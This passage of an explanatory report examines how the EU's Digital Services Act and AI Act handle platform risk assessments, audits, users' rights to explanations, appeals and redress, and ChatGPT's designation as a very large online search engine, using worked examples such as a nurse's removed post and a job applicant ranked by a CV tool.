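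Earlier preliminary findings, from the first half of 2026, concern children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. Sarah K reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" because the company had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many young children use its services and how vulnerable they are. Outside evidence is especially important here because children under 13 have to lie about their age to get an account.

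The Commission has also issued preliminary findings about addictive design on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. These concern the same features as the worked example of teenagers losing sleep, including infinite scroll and autoplay. According to Sarah K, the Commission also objects that minors on TikTok can make their accounts public, which lets the platform recommend their videos to strangers. The European Commission's (2026) round-up of November's digital news includes a further preliminary finding against TikTok. None of these findings has yet led to a decision.

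### Auditors who depend on their clients

Critics of audits that companies choose and pay for sometimes speak of "audit washing", where a company uses an audit to look compliant without changing much. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", where auditors come to depend financially or structurally on the companies they audit.

The best evidence for this concern comes from X. In the first round of audits, only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative verdicts on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and data use affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data-related risks but did not produce it. X also leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and it counts this reduced visibility as a safeguard. FTI expected it to also consider whether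 leaving the posts up created a risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG found that X received no negative verdict on any individual duty in the second round, though the overall audit opinion was still negative because of the many investigations.

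Changing auditors is legal, and regular changes can protect independence. Albert found that only X and AliExpress had changed auditors among the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits. But the order of events at X makes an innocent explanation for its change less convincing, because BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised auditors not to judge matters under investigation.

That group, the European Contact Group, also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which together carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Its stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He notes that the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts whether the law allows them to withhold an opinion for this reason, and that the Commission had not formally addressed the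 question by December 2025.

The industry's argument would excuse auditors from giving almost any opinion, because they can almost never be sure of having seen everything. The rules therefore ask for reasonable assurance instead of certainty. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, so the public had no auditor's view of those risk assessments. The Commission has since fined AliExpress and issued preliminary findings against the other three.

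Even an independent auditor's negative verdict has consequences only if the company accepts it or a regulator acts on it. Pornhub refuses to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning, and Pornhub was non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, Scott and Jahangir report. Pornhub carried on as before despite the criticism.

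The Commission has criticised superficial assessments more openly than superficial audits. When it fined Temu, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". In the Temu and Meta cases, the Commission mainly names evidence from sources other than the platforms' assessments and audits, such as product tests, customs data and complaints that came through national regulators. BEUC says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that it also supplied evidence on Meta's scam advertisements. The Commission's announcements do not mention audit reports, although their lists of evidence are not exhaustive. Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, so the Commission may have had little to use in that case.

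Solarova and colleagues mention several alternatives, including state-funded independent auditing bodies and compulsory rotation of audit firms. Rotation would have a limited effect because three firms did most of the first audits and belong to the same industry group. A public body would take control of the contract away from the platforms, but governments would have to compete with them to hire engineers who can test a recommender system. Lawmakers may be able to consider such changes, as the European Commission is collecting evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

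### Between the yearly reports

Companies have shown that they can update a document every year, but there is much less evidence that they keep assessing risks between updates, which a service that changes every week would require.

The law's main safeguard between reports is the assessment a company must make before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on risks. TikTok did not make one for TikTok Lite, an app with a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, and later withdrew the programme from the EU. At least three first-round auditors, those of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal rules on when such an assessment is necessary. Albert observes that they did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. A year later, KPMG found that companies still needed to document more carefully how they assess new products and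 functions.

The Commission described a similar weakness in its preliminary findings on Temu. It said that Temu often did not follow up on the results of spot checks. Spot checks are a form of continuous assessment only if the company acts on the results. If inspectors test 50 toys in March and 20 fail, for example, the company could remove those 20 in April, test more toys from the same sellers and revise its estimate of the risk.

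The third-round reports are somewhat more encouraging, because companies have added new risks and no longer treat AI as a distant concern. But many of the changes on child safety followed the Commission's guidelines, which suggests that companies respond to regulators at least as much as to their own data. This is less useful when regulators are slow. The Commission fined Temu two years after BEUC's complaints, and published its preliminary findings on scams in the Meta case more than two and a half years after opening it.

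None of the studies or cases so far describes a convincing example of continuous assessment, such as a platform changing its recommender system in March because its February figures showed more children awake at 2 a.m. Companies may well make such changes without reporting them, but they have a strong reason to mention them in a document meant to show that they manage their risks.

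## What can users see, ask for and contest?

Yearly risk assessments and audits do little for someone who has just lost an Instagram post or a job opportunity, but the two laws also give people more direct rights over individual decisions. Under the DSA, a person can learn something about how a platform works, get reasons for a decision and contest it, usually without paying. These rights already apply. The AI Act offers less, and most of what it offers people affected by high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027.

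Suppose a nurse in Lyon posts a drawing on Instagram showing how to check a breast for lumps, and an automated filter removes it as nudity. Suppose also that a woman who spent three years at home with her child applies for a warehouse job at the supermarket chain, and the CV tool ranks her 310th out of 400.

### Advertisements and recommended posts

The nurse can see why Instagram shows her a particular advertisement. Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to label every advertisement, name who placed it and who paid for it, and give the main criteria used to choose her as a viewer. Platforms may not target advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data. For example, a fertility clinic can target her because she is 34 and lives in Lyon, but not because Instagram has profiled her as infertile.

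Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the most significant criteria they use to recommend posts, and why some count for more than others. An Instagram user might learn that viewing time matters a lot, but she has no right to an explanation of why Instagram recommended a particular video.

Users can turn off some personalisation. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large services to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that doesn't use profiling. Under Article 27, a platform that offers several versions must let people switch between them at any time, directly from where the recommendations appear.

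The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the feed that isn't based on profiling hard to find, and returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in interim proceedings that both practices broke the DSA. It ordered Meta to make the choice of feed easy to find and to remember it, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The group could get this order without waiting for the Commission to finish an investigation.

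Very large services must also keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements under Article 39. For each advertisement, the archive records the content, who paid, when it ran, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached. Each entry stays until a year after the advertisement last appeared. A journalist could use the archive to check whether a political party promises one thing to pensioners and another to students.

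In May 2025, the Commission preliminarily found TikTok's advertising archive inadequate, and TikTok responded with binding commitments. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok will show the whole advertisement as it appeared in people's feeds, including its links, and will update the archive faster. The links matter because a scam advertisement can look harmless until someone opens the page it links to.

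But the archive shows less about advertisements that a platform has removed as illegal or against its terms. Article 39 requires the platform to replace the content and the advertiser's name with the reasons for removal. This keeps fraudulent links out of public view, but it also stops victims from using the archive to find out who paid for the advertisement.

### The fine on X

Two of the three breaches behind the Commission's first DSA fine concerned information of this kind. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after proceedings began (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The breaches were X's blue checkmark, an advertising archive that contained incorrect information and was hard for researchers to use, and X's obstruction of researchers' access to public data.

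When X was still Twitter, the blue checkmark meant the company had verified who was behind an account. X now gives it to anyone who pays for a premium subscription. *Renting credibility*, a BEUC post by Samyn and Rossetti (2026), points out that X changed the badge's meaning but not its appearance. A scammer can therefore buy a badge that many people still read as proof of identity.

The Commission treated X's paid badge as deceptive design, which Article 25 of the DSA prohibits. That article doesn't apply to practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers, so a company could argue that a misleading paid badge belongs under consumer law instead. Samyn and Rossetti also think a clearer badge would not be enough, and want X to change how its algorithm treats accounts with a badge.

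X has been slow to fix its archive and data access. The Commission accepted its plan for doing so on 16 July 2026 and gave it six months to carry the plan out, followed by an outside audit. The Board for Digital Services had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points in response before accepting the plan. If X uses the full six months, people will get a better archive more than three years after the case began.

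X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The US Justice Department announced on 24 September 2026 that it had applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department argues that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replies that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens.

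### What the AI Act requires companies to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026:

- Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
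- Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into categories from biometric data.

The duty to add machine-readable marks now covers both old and new generators, because the deadline for those already on the market before August passed on 2 December 2026. The marks are usually invisible, so a viewer benefits only if a platform's software reads them and shows a label. The DSA does not directly require platforms to do this, although Article 35 lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that very large services may take against risks.

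The duty to disclose deepfakes also has a large gap because it applies only to deployers, which excludes people who use AI privately. An advertising agency that fakes a video of a footballer must disclose that it is fake, but a fan who makes the same video for fun does not have to.

None of this helps the job applicant, who never interacts with the CV tool or sees the ranking it produces. From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people like her when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make a decision about them. A separate rule requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't cover her because she doesn't work there yet.

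### Reasons for a removed post

The nurse should receive a statement of reasons from Instagram by the time it removes her drawing. Under Article 17 of the DSA, the statement must cover what Instagram did, which facts it relied on, which rule she broke, whether it used automated tools, and how she can contest the decision. The duty applies to every hosting service that knows how to contact the person. It also covers suspended accounts, lost payments and demotion, where a post stays up but fewer people see it. Without a statement, users may mistake demotion for a lack of interest in their posts.

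In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, and 1% because content was reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). French law almost certainly permits the nurse's drawing, but to get it restored, she has to show that it doesn't break Instagram's rule on nudity or that Instagram applied the rule unfairly.

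Platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. So the filter that misclassified the nurse's drawing probably removed it in Portugal and Poland as well as in France.

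Automation on this scale probably also affects the reasons users receive. Article 17 requires those reasons to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. A statement that named only the nudity rule would give the nurse little information she couldn't guess. She would have something specific to contest if it also identified the part of the drawing that triggered the filter.

### Reasons for a rejected application

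The applicant must ask for an explanation. The law that entitles her to one depends on the date and on how the supermarket made its decision.

| | DSA, Article 17 | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The hosting service, unprompted | The organisation responsible for the data, on request | The deployer, on request |
| Which decisions | Removing or demoting posts, suspending accounts, stopping payments | Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Decisions with such effects based on the output of most Annex III systems |
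| Does it still apply if a person decides? | Yes | Generally not, if the person's review is genuine | Yes |
| What the person learns | Facts, rule, use of automation, ways to contest | How the system actually used their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Usable in December 2026? | Yes | Yes | No |

The GDPR is her best route today. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened it on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result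 could be.

The applicant could use that kind of explanation to find out where the tool would have ranked her without the three-year gap. If the answer is 40th, she has strong evidence of what went wrong. The supermarket couldn't refuse just by calling the answer a trade secret. The Court requires a company that claims this to submit the information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

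But the GDPR right applies only if the decision counts as automated. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A recruiter who reads only the top five CVs relies heavily on the ranking, so the applicant would have a good argument that the ranking was an automated decision. If the recruiter carefully read all 400 CVs and still rejected her, she would probably have no right to this explanation, even if the ranking influenced the decision.

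Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers to give people a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions made with AI that significantly affect them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies even when a human takes the final decision. It does not apply to AI in critical infrastructure, or where other EU law already provides the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it until the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027. Even in 2028, the applicant may get nothing if the tool falls under the exemption for older systems. That exemption covers "operators", which include deployers under the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, so the supermarket would probably owe her neither notice nor an explanation under the Act. She would then have to rely on the GDPR.

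The new right also has weak penalties. Article 86 is missing from the Act's list of duties that carry fines, so the consequences of ignoring a request depend largely on national law. Article 86 also sets no deadline for a reply, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month. And the supermarket can explain only what it understands. If the software company has described the score as "overall suitability", the supermarket may give the applicant only that description.

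### Reporting illegal content, and Meta's commitments

Suppose a scammer copies the nurse's drawing to sell a fake cancer test on Facebook. Article 16 of the DSA requires hosting services to give people an easy way to find and use a tool for reporting content they consider illegal. If the nurse reports the scam, Facebook must confirm receipt of her report, decide on it carefully and without undue delay, tell her the outcome, and explain how to challenge it. It must also tell her if it used automation.

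For years, Meta made it unnecessarily hard to report content. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission criticised both Meta's reporting tools and its appeals. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Ströbele Romero (2026) recalls the Commission's view that the process was so long and demanding that many people gave up. Platforms then never learned of the content, so they had no reason to remove it.

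On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out on Facebook and Instagram. EUbusiness lists the changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the reporting tool | 11 to 20 clicks | At most two clicks |
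| Saying what is illegal | A legal explanation | A choice of common categories, such as fraud |
| Link and name of a signed-in user | Typed in by hand | Filled in automatically |
| Wording | Prompts to consult a lawyer first | No emotionally manipulative language |
| Explaining an appeal | Not possible | A text box |
| Evidence for an appeal | Not possible | Up to three files |

Meta will also separate reports of illegal content more clearly from reports that a post breaks Meta's rules. This matters because Article 16 applies only to content that the person reporting it considers illegal, so someone who picks the wrong form could lose the right to a reasoned answer without noticing.

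The simpler form may produce reports with less legal effect. Under Article 16, a report can remove a platform's protection from liability for the content only if it lets a careful company see, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. A nurse's report that only ticks "fraud" may not meet that standard, but it probably would if the nurse also explained that no such cancer test exists. Meta should therefore include space for an optional explanation.

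Faster reporting also does not help someone whose report gets no proper answer. In KPMG's count of audit verdicts, companies failed the duty to answer reports properly more often than any other.

Ströbele Romero doubts that adding a text box and attachments to appeals will help much against wrongful account suspensions, because Meta seems to automate appeals as well as moderation. Repro Uncensored, a campaign group that monitors online censorship, told her it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. The group wants Meta to explain who examines the new evidence and the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. These reports come from people who sought out a campaign group, so they don't show how common the problem is.

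The Commission accepted the commitments and closed this part of its case without a fine. It told Ströbele Romero that this did not mean Meta followed every rule on reporting, and that it could open new proceedings. Meta's commitments concern the forms, which an inspector can check by counting clicks. The quality of the decisions made after someone submits a form is harder to check, and the Commission currently has no open case against Meta about moderation or appeals.

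### Appealing to the platform

The nurse has at least six months to appeal against the removal of her drawing. Under Article 20, online platforms must provide a free electronic complaints system and reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives them sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave these decisions to software alone. Small firms are exempt unless their platform is very large. The nurse can also use this system if Facebook refuses to remove the fake cancer test.

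According to the European Commission, users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. These reversals show that a very large number of mistakes were easy enough to correct once somebody complained. The 30% rate doesn't apply to all moderation decisions, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

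The figures amount to about 226,000 appeals a day. At two minutes each, about 940 people working eight hours a day could read them all, which is not many for the whole industry. Article 20 doesn't require people to read every appeal. A platform could let software propose every answer while a few staff check a sample, and could still argue that qualified people supervised the decisions.

The right to appeal covers decisions about posts, accounts, payments and reports, but not the design of the service. A teenager who loses sleep because of TikTok's autoplay cannot appeal, because TikTok has made no decision about her. Someone who dislikes what a recommender system shows them cannot appeal either, but they can choose the version without profiling or complain to an authority.

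### Out-of-court settlement

If Instagram rejects her appeal, the nurse can take the dispute to any settlement body that a national regulator has certified. She could also go there directly. Article 21 sets out how it works:

- The body must be independent of platforms and users, and may not link its members' pay to the outcome.
- It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases.
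- It charges the user nothing or a nominal fee.
- If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees and the user's reasonable expenses.
- If the platform wins, it still bears its own costs, unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

The nurse therefore risks little, but the settlement body cannot bind either side. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, and Courthouse News notes that repeated refusals to provide evidence could attract regulators' attention. If Instagram takes part properly, loses and still refuses to restore the drawing, the settlement body can do nothing more.

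Settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms of all kinds received an average of about 41 million internal appeals every six months. The two figures cover different sets of platforms, but the gap is so wide that this difference hardly matters. Almost nobody who loses an appeal takes the dispute to a settlement body, perhaps because few people know they can.

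The Commission describes the overturned decisions as "restoring content and accounts", but its figures don't show that platforms restored them. The dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding, so some of those posts may still be offline. Article 24 requires each platform to publish the share of disputes in which it carried out the body's decision, but the Commission's announcement gives no such rate, so readers can't tell how often platforms comply when users win.

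Groups can also use the system. Courthouse News reports that organisations including Slovakia's digiQ and Poland's NEVER AGAIN Association sent one settlement centre large batches of complaints about racist and antisemitic posts that platforms had left online. A batch can reveal a pattern that a single complaint can't, such as a platform removing a slur in English but leaving it up in Slovak.

### Complaining to an authority

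Both laws let people complain to a regulator, but they give the person a different role.

Under Article 53 of the DSA, the nurse, or an organisation acting on her behalf, can complain to the coordinator in her country, which in France is the media regulator Arcom. Arcom assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, forwards it to the Irish coordinator, because Meta has its EU headquarters in Dublin. The nurse has the right to be heard and to be told how the complaint is progressing. But the regulators examine whether Meta follows the DSA, and neither has to decide whether her drawing should go back up.

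Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, including a trade union or a journalist whom the system never affected. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it doesn't have to decide the applicant's case or order the supermarket to reconsider her. The Act doesn't give her a right to be heard either. Article 85 already applies, so she could use it now to report a chatbot presented as human, but a complaint about the high-risk duties would fail until those duties apply.

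The AI Act also has no equivalent of the DSA's appeals and settlement bodies. An employer does not have to provide a complaints system for rejected applicants, and no outside body reviews individual decisions. Article 86 can help the applicant understand why the tool ranked her 310th, but she has to rely on another law to change the outcome.

### Compensation and collective actions

Article 54 of the DSA lets users claim compensation for loss or damage that a platform caused by breaking its duties under the law. The nurse can go to court at any stage, without first appealing or trying settlement, but she will find it hard to prove a loss. A photographer who lost three bookings because his account was suspended can produce the cancelled orders. The nurse lost the chance to explain breast checks to 2,000 followers, and she has no financial records to prove it.

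Collective actions suit small individual losses better than separate lawsuits do. The EU's law on representative actions lets approved consumer organisations sue over breaches of the DSA or the AI Act. In 2025, the Dutch foundation SOMI brought collective actions against TikTok and X in Berlin, relying partly on the DSA. Such cases can be slow and expensive, but one judgment can cover thousands of people who would never have sued alone.

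The job applicant is in a weaker position. The AI Act contains no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed job. Representative actions protect consumers, and a job applicant usually isn't one. A person refused a loan by a credit-scoring system would more easily count as a consumer.

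She can still sue the supermarket for sex discrimination. EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination. In 2012, in a case brought by a rejected applicant, Galina Meister, the Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count among those facts. The explanation under the GDPR or Article 86 is therefore valuable mainly as evidence. An explanation showing that three years of childcare moved her from 40th to 310th would be much stronger evidence than a standard rejection email.

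### Do complaints change the risk assessments?

Individual complaints reach companies' risk assessments only indirectly. Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large service to consider how its moderation affects systemic risks, but does not specifically require the service to analyse complaints. Articles 15 and 24 require platforms to publish figures on complaints, including the grounds, outcomes, median time taken and number of reversals. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is.

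These figures could be very useful in a risk assessment. Suppose 1,000 health workers appeal after Instagram removes their medical drawings, and Instagram restores 600 of them. The filter may still repeat the same mistakes. A good assessment would examine why the filter confuses medical drawings with nudity, whether this happens more often in some languages, and how many people never appealed. A company that knew about a 60% reversal rate and ignored it would struggle to argue that it had assessed its risks diligently.

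Settlement cases have a slightly clearer route. The bodies report their outcomes and any shortcomings to the national coordinators each year, and every two years the coordinators must identify systematic problems in how the bodies work. Article 35 also lists carrying out settlement decisions as one way a very large service can reduce risks. But a platform could restore every post a settlement body told it to and still leave the filter unchanged.

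So far, there is better evidence that complaints influence regulators. When the Commission accused Meta of making illegal content too hard to report, officials said they had "hundreds of complaints" about its platforms, according to heise's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. BEUC's complaints helped start the case against Temu. In both cases the company changed its plans after the Commission stepped in, although it had been able to collect similar complaints from its own customers for years.

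Complaints also give a skewed picture of harm. Someone who earns a living on Instagram will contest the loss of their account, while a 14-year-old who sees a frightening video will probably just keep scrolling. A platform that assessed its risks only from complaints would learn a lot about wrongly removed posts but very little about compulsive use.

Under the AI Act, the skew will be worse because many affected people won't know they have anything to complain about. If the rejected applicant does write to the supermarket, the supermarket must inform the software company only when it has reason to think the tool presents a risk or has caused a serious incident, and one letter may not be reason enough. The company may collect applicants' complaints as part of its monitoring, but the Act doesn't require it to, and the applicant has no right to know whether her letter reached the company.

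## Which rules apply when a chatbot falls under both laws?

ChatGPT comes under both laws, whereas a CV tool comes under the AI Act and Instagram mostly under the DSA. OpenAI has duties under the AI Act as the provider of the chatbot and of the general-purpose models behind it. On 31 August 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules.

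The Commission relied on OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Search Engine Journal reports that this figure covers the six months to 31 March 2026 and counts only use of ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a later figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

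### Is a service that writes answers a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Google traditionally returned a list of links, whereas ChatGPT reads web pages and writes an answer. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, February 2026) noted that no court had yet interpreted this definition for generative AI.

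The best argument for calling ChatGPT a search engine is that the DSA's definition covers results "in any format". *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) also cites Recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into one answer as a way to provide a search engine. ChatGPT gets results from outside search companies, and people can make it their browser's default search. Its coverage is incomplete because some websites block it, but Google doesn't index the whole web either.

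The argument is weaker when ChatGPT answers from the model alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge in a way that works like an index. This stretches the definition a long way, because ChatGPT searches no websites then and the user cannot trace the answer to a page. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so the weaker argument would apply to more than half.

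A platform, by contrast, stores what users provide and makes it available to the public at their request. Ordinary chats are not available to the public in this sense, since even a shared chat is visible only to people with the link. Custom GPTs are, because paying users set up these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and other users can find and use them. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform. But they found no public figures on how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the platform part reaches 45 million users.

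Others doubt that either label fits, because the DSA covers companies that handle other people's content and ChatGPT generates its own. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse cite, argue that a model's output cannot count as hosted content because the user didn't provide it. João Pedro Quintais of the University of Amsterdam sees ChatGPT as a search engine, a platform and something like a publisher all at once, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, but the DSA has no category for publishers.

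The label could also affect liability. A hosting service is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload until it knows about it. The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI this protection by implying that ChatGPT's answers are third-party material. The label alone would not have done so, because the protection covers information that a user provides, and someone who asks a question hasn't provided the answer. But OpenAI could have used the label to argue for protection in court.

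The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. It had earlier hinted that a chatbot's classification could depend on the service it is part of. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports that an official said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X.

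The rights to appeal and to out-of-court settlement, and the specific duty to protect minors in Article 28, apply to online platforms. If ChatGPT is classified only as a search engine, users can rely on these rules at most for the parts that work like a platform, such as custom GPTs.

### What the designation covers

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* names ChatGPT as a whole, although the user figure covers only search. In early September, The Next Web had not seen the full decision, and experts told Politico that OpenAI's exact duties were hard to determine without it.

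On a narrow reading, the designation covers only what ChatGPT retrieves. The Next Web gives the example of a voter in a local election. If the voter asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the DSA's strictest rules should apply, but they may not apply if the voter then discusses with it whom to choose.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a broader reading is possible. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they think the chat function could count as a related system. The Commission also says it can now investigate related systems "where applicable". But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, and OpenAI could cite that precedent to defend the narrow reading.

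The broader reading makes more sense in practice. ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search, and it can do so halfway through a conversation. The voter might get the list of candidates from a search and the advice from the model alone, on the same screen and in the same tone. A risk assessment that covered only the search results would miss how they make the advice more believable.

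The new duties are clear, at least for search. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, pay for a yearly audit and give researchers access to data. It must also publish an advertising archive, because it announced this summer that companies could advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, because Article 34 of the DSA protects media pluralism. Verfassungsblog cites research in which chatbots' click-through rates were 95.7% lower than those of traditional search.

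### How the AI omnibus connects the two laws

The amended Article 75 of the AI Act makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI in very large services. This changes little for ChatGPT, which the AI Office would supervise anyway because OpenAI also makes the model. It matters more when a platform uses an unrelated company's model. If a social network adds a writing assistant based on such a model, the AI Office supervises the assistant too.

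National authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group, such as a clinic that uses ChatGPT to answer patients' questions. If a national authority suspects OpenAI of a breach, it can ask the AI Office to look into the matter, and the AI Office must tell the authority within four months whether it will act.

In Recital 32 of the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council call the DSA's duties on risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems. The Commission would therefore normally start with OpenAI's DSA reports. Its DSA staff may ask the AI Office about any risk assessment made under the AI Act and whether one of the Act's bans applies. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

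Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, and Article 75 does not repeat the phrase. Passing a DSA audit would therefore not prove that OpenAI complies with the AI Act. OpenAI has a stronger argument in Recital 118 of the original Act, which suggests presuming that a model embedded in a very large service meets the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI could use this argument for misinformation, but it would be weak for loss of control, which the DSA never mentions.

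Under Recital 32 of the omnibus, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose OpenAI's confidential model report shows that the model gave dangerous advice about medicines in 2% of tests. To use that result in a case against OpenAI, the Commission's DSA staff would need the company's consent or would have to request the information again under the DSA.

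This rule may make companies more open with a regulator, because they know what it will do with their answers. But both groups of officials work for the Commission, and the rule lets the company under investigation slow their work. The binding version in Article 75a(8) is narrower than the recital, because it restricts only information that the AI Office collects under that article when supervising AI systems. Companies submit model reports under other provisions, so for those reports the only basis for the omnibus's consent rule is the recital.

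If both laws lead to fines for the same conduct, authorities must take the earlier fine into account so that the total stays proportionate.

### One wrong answer about heart medicine

Suppose the man who stopped taking his heart medicine on a chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital had been using ChatGPT.

OpenAI's duties as the maker of the model do little to prevent this kind of error. Bad medical advice is not one of the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks, and OpenAI could leave it out, like the CV tool's ranking error, because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. So OpenAI might never test for such errors under the AI Act, but might still have to report the man's case as a serious incident if it learns of it. ChatGPT is also not a high-risk system in this example, because OpenAI offers it for general use and not as a medical device.

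The DSA is a better fit because Article 34 lists public health among the risks that providers must assess. OpenAI would have to consider how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, which sources it prefers and how confident it sounds. Even if only one in ten of ChatGPT's 185.6 million users asked one health question a month, and only one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, about 18,600 people a month would receive dangerous advice. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite a 31% fall in visits to health information websites since June 2024, so fewer people may be checking what a chatbot tells them.

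OpenAI could reduce the risk by making ChatGPT rely on official medicine leaflets, or by having it tell people to call a pharmacist before they stop a treatment. OpenAI would then need to measure whether people make that call.

How far the DSA helps may depend on how ChatGPT produced the answer:

| | ChatGPT searched the web | The model answered alone |
|---|---|---|
| Must the DSA risk assessment cover it? | Yes | Only on the broader reading of the designation |
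| Can the man see where the advice came from? | Usually, through the links | No |
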